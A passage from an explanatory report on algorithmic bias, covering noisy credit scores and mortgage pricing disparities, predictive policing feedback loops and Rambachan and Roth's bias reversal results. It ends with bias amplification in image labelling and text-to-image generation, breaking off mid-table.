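Noise can hurt a group even when the score is right on average. Suppose two groups have the same spread of true creditworthiness, with a mean of *μ* and a variance of *σ*². The score *s* equals a person's true creditworthiness plus a random error with variance *τ*². If both follow a normal distribution, as Blattner and Nelson assume, a lender's best estimate for the applicant is:

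estimate = *μ* + *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) × (*s* − *μ*)

The noisier the score, the closer the lender's estimate should be to the group's average. Suppose creditworthiness has a mean *μ* of 50 and a standard deviation *σ* of 10 in both groups, and the score's error has a standard deviation of 5 in the first group and 11 in the second. Blattner and Nelson estimated the same ratio, 2.2, between minority and other applicants. An applicant with a score of 65 gets an estimate of 62 in the first group and about 57 in the second. If the lender approves estimates of 60 or more, applicants need a score of 62.5 in the first group and 72 in the second. The lender approves 13% of the first group and 7% of the second, although 16% of each group would qualify if the scores had no error.

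With a cut-off of 40, noise would instead increase approvals, because lenders would mistake weak applicants for average ones. But in the mortgage market that Blattner and Nelson modelled, giving everyone equally precise scores would cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have approved even by their own commercial standards.

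Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave minority borrowers more weight in the fitting, and used machine learning on hundreds of features, but the gap in accuracy between groups hardly changed. About half of it came from what was in the credit files, such as few loans, short histories and past defaults. A lender that wants to judge these applicants better has to find new information about them, which costs money.

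### Higher prices at equal risk

Some borrowers pay more even when they pose no more risk to the lender. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases among loans insured by the FHA or guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that back much of the mortgage market. These bodies take on most of the cost of default and charge for it. Any difference in rates that remains after accounting for that charge is hard to explain by creditworthiness.

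Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more for mortgages, by over $450 million a year in total, and the difference was larger in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Lenders that took applications by algorithm, without a face-to-face meeting, still had disparities. These were similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and somewhat smaller on FHA loans in 2009–2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018–2019.

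Incentives are one explanation. A lender earns more from customers who do not shop around, and software that sets prices for profit can charge more where competition is weak, regardless of how likely the borrower is to default.

Hollier (2020) reports a more reassuring result in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*. Federal Reserve economists found that black and Hispanic borrowers had interest rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher, at most $60 a year on a $200,000 loan. These borrowers had also paid fewer points, the upfront fees that buy a lower rate, and this offset the higher rates. Someone who compares only interest rates can therefore mistake a different choice of contract for discrimination.

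But a study from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, did count upfront costs and still found a gap. Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar white borrowers on a conventional $200,000 loan, and $542 more on an FHA loan, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*. Some overcharging at equal risk seems likely, though its size depends heavily on which costs and loans one counts.

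### Regulation B after July 2026

Bartlett and colleagues judged lenders by a disparate impact standard. Until July 2026 that standard, also called the effects test, was part of Regulation B, the rule through which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau's revised text states that the act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". This is the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulation has included this position, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The bureau received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

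Two advocacy groups and two companies sued in May. One of the companies, SolasAI, helps lenders find and reduce bias in their models. The plaintiffs argue that the statute itself allows disparate impact claims, so the bureau had no power to abolish them. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that the judge's schedule for written arguments runs until January 12, 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau.

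For now, a lender that does not intend to discriminate and whose model does not use race as an input faces little legal risk under Regulation B, even if the model rejects many good borrowers because their credit files contain little history. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the bureau's rule does not amend it.

### Whether an accurate lender can be biased

Lenders can answer much of this by pointing to defaults. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues show that black and Hispanic applicants are much more likely than white applicants to be refused a mortgage, but that those who get one are also more likely to default. Lenders can argue that they are reporting a fact about the world when they predict this correctly. Approving people who cannot repay can also harm them, since they may lose their house and savings and damage their credit record.

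This answer is partly right, because a correct forecast has no statistical bias. But the defence does not justify charging some borrowers more than others who pose the same risk. It is also weak for applicants with little credit history, because the lender predicts their average risk correctly but misjudges many individuals.

The FHA could have made the same defence. Its officials believed that house prices fell when black families moved into white areas, and Fishback and colleagues, citing later research, accept that in the racial climate of the time they often did. The forecast was therefore roughly accurate, but they add that the FHA probably helped make it so, because its refusal to insure such areas probably made the falls worse. An important difference is that a modern lender looks at a person's own finances rather than the race of the neighbours, though some of those finances result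 from the FHA's decisions.

An accurate forecast also doesn't determine how lenders should respond to the risk. In the 1930s, the leaders of savings and loan associations, which were local lenders, shared the FHA's prejudices, but the associations kept lending in districts that the FHA avoided. Where they expected trouble, they asked for larger down payments or shorter terms. MIT Sloan describes a proposal that goes further by pooling the risk among all borrowers instead of charging each person for their own, so that safer borrowers would pay more and riskier ones less.

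## Police records: when biased data is amplified and when it is reversed

Police forces never learn about all the crime that occurs, whereas a mortgage lender eventually finds out which of its borrowers repaid. An offence enters police records only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it, so the records depend on where officers go and who is willing to call the police, as well as on how much crime there is.

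A model trained on biased police records can copy their bias. It can also amplify it, because its predictions influence where officers look next. But prejudiced searches can sometimes produce a model that favours the group the officers were prejudiced against.

### Outcomes known only for some people

Courts face the same problem of selective labels as the lender in the loan example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how it arises with bail. The court later learns whether a defendant released before trial returned for the trial or committed another crime, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

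Suppose judges tend to release defendants who seem steady in court, but case files don't record how defendants behaved there. A risk score trained on released defendants learns how often the steady ones reoffend. It then applies that rate to everyone with a similar file, and so underestimates the risk of the people judges detained.

When a model chooses whom to accept, the resulting records can seem to confirm its choices. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone of that type has a good outcome.

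Police records are selective by place as well as by person. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates "reported" incidents, which residents call in, from "discovered" incidents, which officers find on patrol. Drug sales, unlike burglaries, usually have no victim to report them, so whether they are recorded depends much more on whether an officer was nearby.

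### Drug crime in Oakland

Measuring bias in police records requires a separate measure of crime to compare them with. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated illegal drug use in Oakland, California. They built a synthetic population, a set of made-up residents with the same demographic mix as the real city, and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a map.

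Adjusted for population density, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but recorded drug crime was concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas. These had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest sellers of predictive policing software. The algorithm derives from models of earthquake aftershocks. It predicts the rate of crime in each square at time *t* as:

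*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the square's usual crime rate. Each crime recorded in the square at an earlier time *tᵢ* raises the prediction by an amount that depends on *θ* and fades at a speed set by *ω*. Every day the squares with the highest predictions become hotspots, and officers give them extra attention.

The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In this run the patrols had no effect on the records, so the algorithm only passed on a pattern that was already in them.

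In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to its data. The predictions for targeted squares then pulled further and further away from those for the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac conclude that the software is "predicting future policing, not future crime". The 20% was an assumption, however, so this run shows how a loop could work but not how strong it would be in practice. (A model can also amplify a group difference without any loop, as some picture-labelling systems do.)

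### Patrols follow records, and records follow patrols

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn model from probability theory. The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each of two districts. Every morning somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, that person adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

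Suppose that East and West have the same amount of crime, that the officer always finds some, and that the urn starts with one ball for each district. If the officer goes East on the first day, the chance of going East on the second is two thirds. After another day in East, it rises to three quarters. The chance that the officer spends the first three days in the same district is therefore one half, compared with one quarter if a coin toss decided each day.

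In the long run the share of patrols that go East settles down, but if the urn starts with one ball for each district, every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With more balls at the start, the final share stays closer to the initial one. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If old prejudice has left 60 balls for East and 40 for West, East will end up with about 60% of patrols, give or take five percentage points, and the officer may never discover that the districts are alike.

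On average, then, the loop enlarges a true difference but only preserves a false one. For example, a police force might make 1,000 patrols a day and divide them in proportion to the crimes its officers found the day before. A patrol has a 20% chance of finding a crime in East and a 30% chance in West. If patrols were proportional to crime, West would get 60% of them, but the force starts with an even split.

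| Day | Patrols in East | Patrols in West | Crimes found in East | Crimes found in West | West's share of crimes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 150 | 60% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 3 | 308 | 692 | 62 | 208 | 77% |
| 4 | 229 | 771 | 46 | 231 | 84% |
| 5 | 165 | 835 | 33 | 251 | 88% |

The first day's records give exactly the right answer. On the second day, West has more recorded crime because it has both a higher crime rate and extra patrols, but the force attributes the whole difference to the crime rate, so West's share keeps climbing towards 100%.

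Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn does the same for any difference in crime rates, however small. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets practically every patrol. This can take a very long time, because balls are never removed from the urn, so each new ball changes the mix less than the one before. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, on the average path the second district gets 60% of patrols only after about 14,000 recorded crimes.

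Giving less weight to older crimes, as PredPol does, speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each round. They used Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Over 1,000 simulated days, all patrols ended up going to one of these areas, although its fair share was 56.7%.

### Throwing away some of the records

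Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding some discovered crimes, and a larger share of them in districts with more patrols. If a district got 60% of patrols, the force would discard each crime discovered there with a probability of 60%.

On the second day in the table, the force would keep 72 of West's 180 crimes (40%) and 48 of East's 80 (60%). West's share of the remaining 120 is 60%, which is correct. The method also works when the initial split of patrols is wrong. If both districts had a 20% rate but West got 900 of the 1,000 patrols, officers would find 180 crimes in West and 20 in East. The correction would leave 18 in each district.

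A police force could apply the correction without access to the vendor's code, because it changes only the input data. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol 300 times with Oakland data. The predictions varied widely from run to run without the correction, but varied around the right value with it.

Reports from residents also weaken the loop, since people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose that reports reflect crime rates perfectly and count as much as discoveries. West's share of patrols, *x*, then settles where it equals West's share of all records:

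*x* = 0.3(1 + *x*) / [0.3(1 + *x*) + 0.2(2 − *x*)]

The solution gives West about 65% of patrols, more than its fair share of 60%. Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reports alone do not remove the error, but this surplus is far less alarming than one district getting every patrol. The loop is most dangerous for offences that police find mainly by looking for them.

Reports are also biased, however. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police. Ensign and colleagues' correction does not address this bias, because it assumes that reports and discoveries both follow the true crime rate. They warn that it might fail if that assumption is wrong.

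### The vendor's objections

According to The Markup (2021), PredPol has repeatedly rejected its critics' charges and points out that its algorithm uses no data on race. This defence is weak because location can stand in for race, as it did in the loan model. Other objections to the Oakland study are stronger. The Markup notes that the study used no actual PredPol predictions. PredPol also does not forecast drug crime, and it trains its algorithm on crime reports, whereas the study seemed to use arrests.

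Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, so it was similar to the data PredPol uses. Lum and Isaac chose drugs because a health survey offered an independent measure. People do not always take drugs at home, but about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. Lum added that the loop in the second run would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

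These replies are a good defense of the mechanism, but they do not show whether PredPol's real maps, which mostly concerned burglary and car crime, had a racial bias of similar size.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) offers more direct evidence, from a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human crime analyst had chosen the boxes. Officers got one of the two maps at random and did not know who had made it.

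The table adds up the three divisions, with the researchers' adjustment for an unequal number of days in one of them.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole division | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 49% | 56% |
| Latino | 40% | 34% |
| White | 12% | 10% |

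Across the divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests hardly differed between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and other days. Inside the boxes, black people made up a larger share of arrests on the algorithm's days, but there were so few arrests that the difference could easily be chance. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days. Reported crimes there also rose, from about 1,700 to 3,700, because the algorithm was better at picking places with a lot of crime.

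This is good evidence that the algorithm's maps did not lead to more racially skewed arrests than the analysts' maps. But it cannot show that either set was fair, since the analysts worked in the same department and might have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the arrests themselves were biased and had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

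The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated at random within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both. The trial also targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims tend to report. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism "may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or discretionary crimes instead. Brantingham and his co-author Mohler had a stake in the answer because they co-founded PredPol and served as directors, according to the disclosure in the published version.

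### Evidence from real boxes and from Baltimore

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, looked more closely at what happened inside PredPol's boxes in an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019, police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime maps, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that got patrols with boxes of similar risk that did not.

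Patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, against an average of about nine. The urn model of the feedback loop leaves out this deterrence. If patrols reduce burglary, fewer burglaries enter the records and the algorithm sends fewer patrols to the area, so the loop corrects itself. Recorded traffic offences, by contrast, seemed to rise where officers were present to notice them. PredPol did not use traffic offences in that jurisdiction, but a system that did could send more patrols to an area because of offences that earlier patrols had recorded there.

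Jabri also found a racial effect that the Los Angeles trial had not. In and around the boxes, arrests of white people for serious violence fell, with no matching fall for black people. Jabri found weaker evidence that the patrols led to more traffic arrests of black people. So PredPol may have made the city safer but its policing less equal.

The usual alternative to an algorithm is a hotspot map based on recent crimes, which also has a feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with such maps in a simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, under eight combinations of crime data, reporting and police numbers. PredPol gave black and white neighbourhoods the most equal shares of patrols in five of the eight. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight with PredPol, compared with six with a map based on the past month's crimes, so PredPol might lose its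 advantage in a longer simulation.

The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. PredPol shifted patrols towards black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used all recorded crimes. The simulation treats Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes, so it provides little information about bias already in them. But it does give us reason not to assume that the Oakland result holds for every city and every type of crime.

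### From patrol maps to traffic stops

Police departments have since abandoned many of these systems, often because they did not seem to work. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after the department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions by PredPol (since renamed Geolitica) for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime.

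Other systems made predictions about people. Chicago scored residents on how likely they were to shoot somebody or be shot, and ended the program in 2019. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict crime by profiling individuals. The ban is aimed more at lists like Chicago's than at maps like PredPol's.

The idea has survived in larger products. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's customers, and its *PlateRanger and CrimeTracer Integration* still advertises a patrol tool named ResourceRouter. Police also use AI for many other jobs. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations and proof* (2026) describes New Jersey officers who use it to draft incident reports.

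The nearest thing to a revival of predictive policing is a US Border Patrol program that monitors drivers. According to Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, the program scans records from automated licence plate readers and flags vehicles whose movements look suspicious, so that officers can pull them over. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity. According to the report, as quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, local police then stop drivers who are not suspected of a specific crime.

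Stops like these produce a different kind of record from a patrol map. Officers learn whether a car contained anything illegal only if they search it. A model trained on past searches therefore has selective labels for people rather than places, and here prejudice can have a surprising effect.

### A model of prejudiced searches

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, set out to test the common belief that biased data must produce a biased model. In their account, a police officer decides whether to search a pedestrian by weighing the chance of finding contraband against the cost of the search. The officer carries out the search if:

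E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] ≥ *c* − *τR*

*Y* is 1 if the person carries contraband and 0 if not, and the left side is the officer's estimate of the probability that *Y* is 1. This estimate depends on *X*, the facts that later appear in the data, such as age and location, and on *U*, things the officer sees but does not record, such as nervous behaviour. *R* is 1 for black people and 0 for white people. The cost of a search is *c*, and *τ* measures prejudice as the extra reward the officer gets from searching a black person. A more prejudiced officer therefore needs less suspicion to search a black person.

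A data scientist then trains a model on the officers' records, and the result depends on what the model learns to predict. Rambachan and Roth prove three theorems about this:

- If the model learns from the results of searches, using only people whom officers searched, then more prejudice never raises the predicted risk for black people with given recorded features, and can lower it. The predictions for white people stay the same.
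- If the model learns to predict whether officers would search somebody, more prejudice never lowers the prediction for black people, and can raise it.
- If the model learns from everybody, with unsearched people counted as carrying nothing, more prejudice again never lowers the prediction for black people, and can raise it.

Rambachan and Roth call the first result bias reversal and the other two bias inheritance. Reversal happens because a prejudiced officer searches people a fair officer would not. These people are less likely to be carrying contraband, so searches of their group succeed less often.

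### The same records, three predictions

In a simple example, two identical groups, A and B, have 200 people each. In each group, 100 people look nervous, and 30 of them carry contraband. The other 100 look calm, and 10 of them carry contraband. The true rate of carrying contraband is therefore 20% in both groups.

The officers consider a search worthwhile if the chance of finding something is at least 20%. They apply this threshold to group A and search only the nervous people. Their prejudice against group B lowers the threshold for that group by 10 percentage points, to 10%, so they search everyone in it. The records contain each person's group but not whether the person looked nervous.

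| What the model learns from | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Results of searches | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everybody, with the unsearched counted as innocent | 30 of 200 (15%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Whether officers searched the person | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

If the police used the first model instead of officers' judgment and searched everyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more, they would search everyone in group A and nobody in group B. With the second model and a cut-off of 18%, they would search everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

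A smaller prejudice of 5 points would change nothing, because the officers would still leave calm people in group B alone. This is why the theorems are worded "never raises" rather than "always lowers".

Reversing the bias does not make the model fair. The two groups carry contraband equally often, so the first model should not give them different predictions. Its prediction for group B is correct only because officers searched everyone in that group, including 160 innocent people. They searched 70 innocent people in group A. The prediction for group A is too high because the model's data leave out the calm people whom officers let pass.

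More searches of the same kind would not fix this. The records don't show how many of the calm people in group A carry contraband. It could be none or all of them, so the group's true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly obtains only partial answers when a decision-maker saw more than the data shows. It gets exact answers only by assuming that selection did not depend on the missing information and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected.

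### When reversal fails

Reversal requires what economists call taste-based prejudice, in which officers judge the risk of both groups equally well but demand less suspicion before searching one of them. The result still holds if officers make random mistakes in judging risk, provided the mistakes follow a suitable pattern. Rambachan and Roth caution that it may not hold if discrimination comes from stereotypes, or if officers are worse at judging one group than the other.

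The officers must also know something that isn't in the data. If the records in the example included whether each person looked nervous, a model could learn that nervous people in either group carry contraband 30% of the time. Prejudice would then not affect its predictions for nervous people.

Finally, officers have to record the outcome honestly. If they let off more than a third of the people they caught in group A and wrote that they had found nothing, group A's recorded rate would drop below 20%. Group B would then look riskier, and the model would reproduce the bias. The biased flags in the loan model caused the same problem, because the prejudice affected what the lender recorded about its borrowers, not whom it lent to.

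The result also depends on whether the model can distinguish the groups. Without the group column, the first model in the example would pool all 300 searches, 70 of them successful, and predict 23% for everyone. Leaving out race would remove the reversal here, but Rambachan and Roth show that in general it can increase or decrease the gap between groups, depending on how well the other features reveal race.

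Policing is unusual in that prejudice creates more data about the group that suffers it. In hiring or lending it creates less, but the theorem still applies. A manager who is prejudiced against black applicants hires only the black applicants who seem exceptionally good. These employees perform well, and a model trained on employees' performance will favour black applicants. A firm's history of discrimination therefore does not necessarily carry over into a model trained on its records. However, if managers also give black employees unfairly low ratings, the label is no longer accurate and the benefit may disappear.

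### Stop-and-frisk data from New York

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorems with records from New York's stop-and-frisk program, under which police could stop, question and search people on the street. From 2008 to 2013, officers recorded over four million stops and more than 350,000 searches. The researchers used the searches of black and non-Hispanic white people.

They treated age, sex, build, time and place as the recorded features. The officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, represented information that the data scientist never sees. They trained a model on half of the data to predict, from both the recorded features and the stated reason, whether a search would find contraband.

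In the other half, they pretended that officers had searched only the people whose predicted chance was above a threshold. They set different thresholds for black and white people to create different levels of prejudice. At each level, half of the people counted as searched, but black people made up anywhere from 80% to 95% of that half. For each level, they trained three new models without the stated reasons, one for each theorem.

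The results matched the theory. As the artificial prejudice grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer black people in the riskier half of the population, while the other two models placed more of them there.

This shows that the effect can appear with realistic features and limited data. It does not show that New York's actual searches would produce a lenient model, because the researchers created the prejudice themselves in a way that fits their assumptions. They also had to start from people whom officers had searched and assume the recorded finds were accurate.

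### Which kind of record a system uses

The theorems also help explain why patrol maps tend to inherit the bias in police records. PredPol's formula adds up recorded crimes, so a square with no patrols and no reports looks the same as a square with no crime. This is like counting unsearched people as innocent. Ensign and colleagues' correction moves the data closer to crimes found per patrol, which removes the advantage of having more patrols but not the effects of how officers choose whom to search once they arrive.

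The program at St George's is like the model that predicts the search itself, because it learned to copy its selectors' decisions. If a system that flags cars learned from what officers found in the cars they searched, past prejudice against a group of drivers might make it more lenient towards that group, whereas a system that learned which cars officers chose to stop would repeat the prejudice.

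## Picture labelling and generation: outputs more skewed than the data

In the Oakland simulation, the patrol software's bias grew because its own predictions changed the police records. Even without such a feedback loop, a group difference can be larger in a model's outputs than in its training data. This is called bias amplification. Most of the evidence for it comes from systems that label or generate pictures.

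### How 70% becomes 100%

Suppose a model has to label the person in a picture as a man or a woman, and 70% of the cooking pictures in its training data show women. If the model can detect cooking but nothing else in the picture helps, it will be right 70% of the time by always answering "woman". Answering "woman" for a random 70% of the pictures would match the data, but would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training rewards correct answers, so the model answers "woman" every time, and the share of women rises from 70% in the data to 100% in its output.

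Usually some pictures do help the model tell women from men. Suppose that 60 of 100 cooking pictures show the person clearly, the other 40 show only a pair of hands and a pan, and 70% of the people in each set are women. The model labels the clear pictures correctly, as 42 women and 18 men, and labels the other 40 people as women, so its output is 82% women.

The exaggeration comes from turning a probability into a single answer. A model that gave each of the 40 unclear pictures a 70% chance of showing a woman would be calibrated and would not exaggerate the skew.

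In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained a neural network to judge whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but the researchers tilted the training labels so that 53% were "sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network classified 53% of new groups as sad. When the labels were random except for this tilt, so the faces did not help predict them, it classified every group as sad.

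### Men and women in cooking pictures

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured amplification in two collections of web pictures. One labelled what people were doing, and the researchers used about 60,000 of its pictures, covering 212 activities. The other listed the objects in each picture, and the researchers took the person's gender from the captions. Their models predicted gender together with the activity or the objects, so a guess about one could influence the guess about the other.

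For each activity, they calculated the share of pictures that show a woman:

*b*(cooking, woman) = cooking pictures with a woman / (cooking pictures with a woman + cooking pictures with a man)

Amplification is this share in the model's predictions minus the same share in the training data. In the 70% example it is 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30, or 0.12 if 60 of the pictures are clear. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the real training data and 84% in the model's predictions, so amplification was 0.17.

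Zhao and colleagues measured the amplification for the majority gender in each activity and averaged it over all activities, which gave 4 to 5 percentage points, depending on which unseen pictures they used. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but it tended to be larger where the training data was more lopsided. One exception was serving, where men made up 40% of the people in the training data but only 12% in the predictions.

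The researchers then required the share of men in each activity, over a whole batch of pictures, to stay within five percentage points of the share in the training data. Their program labelled every picture, compared the totals with these limits, lowered the scores of the combinations it had used too often, and labelled the pictures again, for up to 100 rounds.

This reduced average amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the predictions often still fell outside the limits it set. The predicted share of men among people cooking rose from 16% to 20%, still far below the 33% in the training data.

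A constraint on totals also gives the model no information about which pictures show men. In the example with 40 unclear pictures, a program could restore the 70% by picking 12 of them at random and relabelling them as men. On average, only 3.6 of those 12 would show men, and the model would make about five more mistakes. Using better information about each picture, where it exists, would be a better remedy.

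### Correcting the measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found faults in this measure. It covers only the group that appears most often with an activity or object, so it can miss changes for other groups. It also ignores how common each group is overall. Men make up about 71% of the people in the collection but appear in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. The measure treats ovens as a male object because men appear in most of those pictures. When the model exaggerated the association with women, the measure therefore recorded a reduction in bias.

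The third fault is that the measure mixes up two kinds of error. A model may think somebody is a woman because the picture shows cooking, or think a picture shows cooking because it contains a woman. Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure each direction separately. For the influence of gender on the predicted activity, the formula is:

amplification = average of ±[*P*(predicted activity | group) − *P*(true activity | group)]

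The average covers every pairing of a group with an activity. Each difference keeps its sign if the group and activity occur together more often than they would by chance, and has its sign reversed otherwise. Suppose 70 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men in a set of kitchen pictures are cooking, and a model labels 85 of the women and 20 of the men as cooking. The difference is +0.15 for women and −0.10 for men. The men's difference becomes +0.10, since predicting too little cooking for men also exaggerates the pattern, and the average is 0.125. For the other direction, the formula compares the predicted and true share of each gender among people who really are cooking.

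Wang and Russakovsky used this distinction to re-examine Zhao and colleagues' finding that their model exaggerated the link between men and computer keyboards. They showed that the model detected too few keyboards in pictures of men. The error came from the part that guessed gender, which too often labelled a person as a man when there was a keyboard in the picture.

That part also applied the label "man" too often overall, to 75.6% of pictures when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky raised the threshold for the label until the totals matched. By the original measure, average amplification for objects then fell from 0.040 to 0.001, much lower than the constraint had achieved. Large errors in opposite directions for individual objects can still average out to near zero, but much of the original effect evidently came from one badly chosen threshold.

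Zero amplification is also a low standard, because a program that copied the St George's selectors perfectly, including their bias, would have met it. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in the COMPAS scores, even though the scores' error rates differed between groups.

### When amplification grows

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used artificial groups so that they could control the bias exactly. They divided ordinary pictures into two arbitrary classes, then inverted the colours of a share ½ − *ε* of the pictures in one class and ½ + *ε* in the other. At *ε* = 0.3, for example, these shares were 20% and 80%. The inverted pictures formed one group and the rest formed the other. The model had to predict each picture's class.

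There was no amplification when the data had no bias. Between that and the maximum, it generally rose with the bias in the data. Several other things affected it:

- **Model size.** Amplification was lowest at a middling size. Small models seemed to rely on the inversion because it was easy to detect, while large ones could use it to become more confident in their answers.
- **Confidence.** Among the larger models, those that were more overconfident also amplified more, though the relation was weak.
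- **Amount of data.** Past a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small amounts also reduced it, probably because the models failed to learn the pattern at all.
- **Training time and accuracy.** Amplification was strongest early in training and mostly declined as accuracy improved, with a slight rise near the end.

Hall and colleagues suspected that the early peak arose because a picture's inversion was easier to recognise than its class. To test this, they swapped the two, so that the model had to predict whether a picture was inverted and the picture's class determined its group. The model then reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. This fits the cooking example, where the model uses the activity as a shortcut because the person is hard to see.

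Developers can't rely on accuracy alone to find the settings that amplify bias least. When Hall and colleagues varied how strongly training penalised complicated models, the most accurate setting was not the one with the least amplification. Their experiments had only two groups and two classes, so the pattern for model size may not hold for much larger systems.

### Captions that mention the exception

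An image generator draws a picture from a written prompt. It starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce different pictures. If women appear in 70% of the cooking pictures in its training data, it need not draw a woman every time, and might draw women in 70 of 100 cooking pictures.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, checked whether Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, does this. Its training pictures and captions were public, so they could compare what went in with what came out. They gave it four prompts for each of 62 occupations, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures per prompt. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures, their measure is:

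amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, so the distance from an even split grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations was 12.57 points.

But the captions differed from the prompts. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. Among engineers, women appeared in 40% of the pictures whose captions mentioned gender and in 10% of the rest. The two groups were roughly equal in size, so women appeared in 25% of the pictures overall. A prompt that just says "engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and the generator's 10% matches the share of women in those pictures.

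Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions were closer to the prompts.

| What they compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts with any captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
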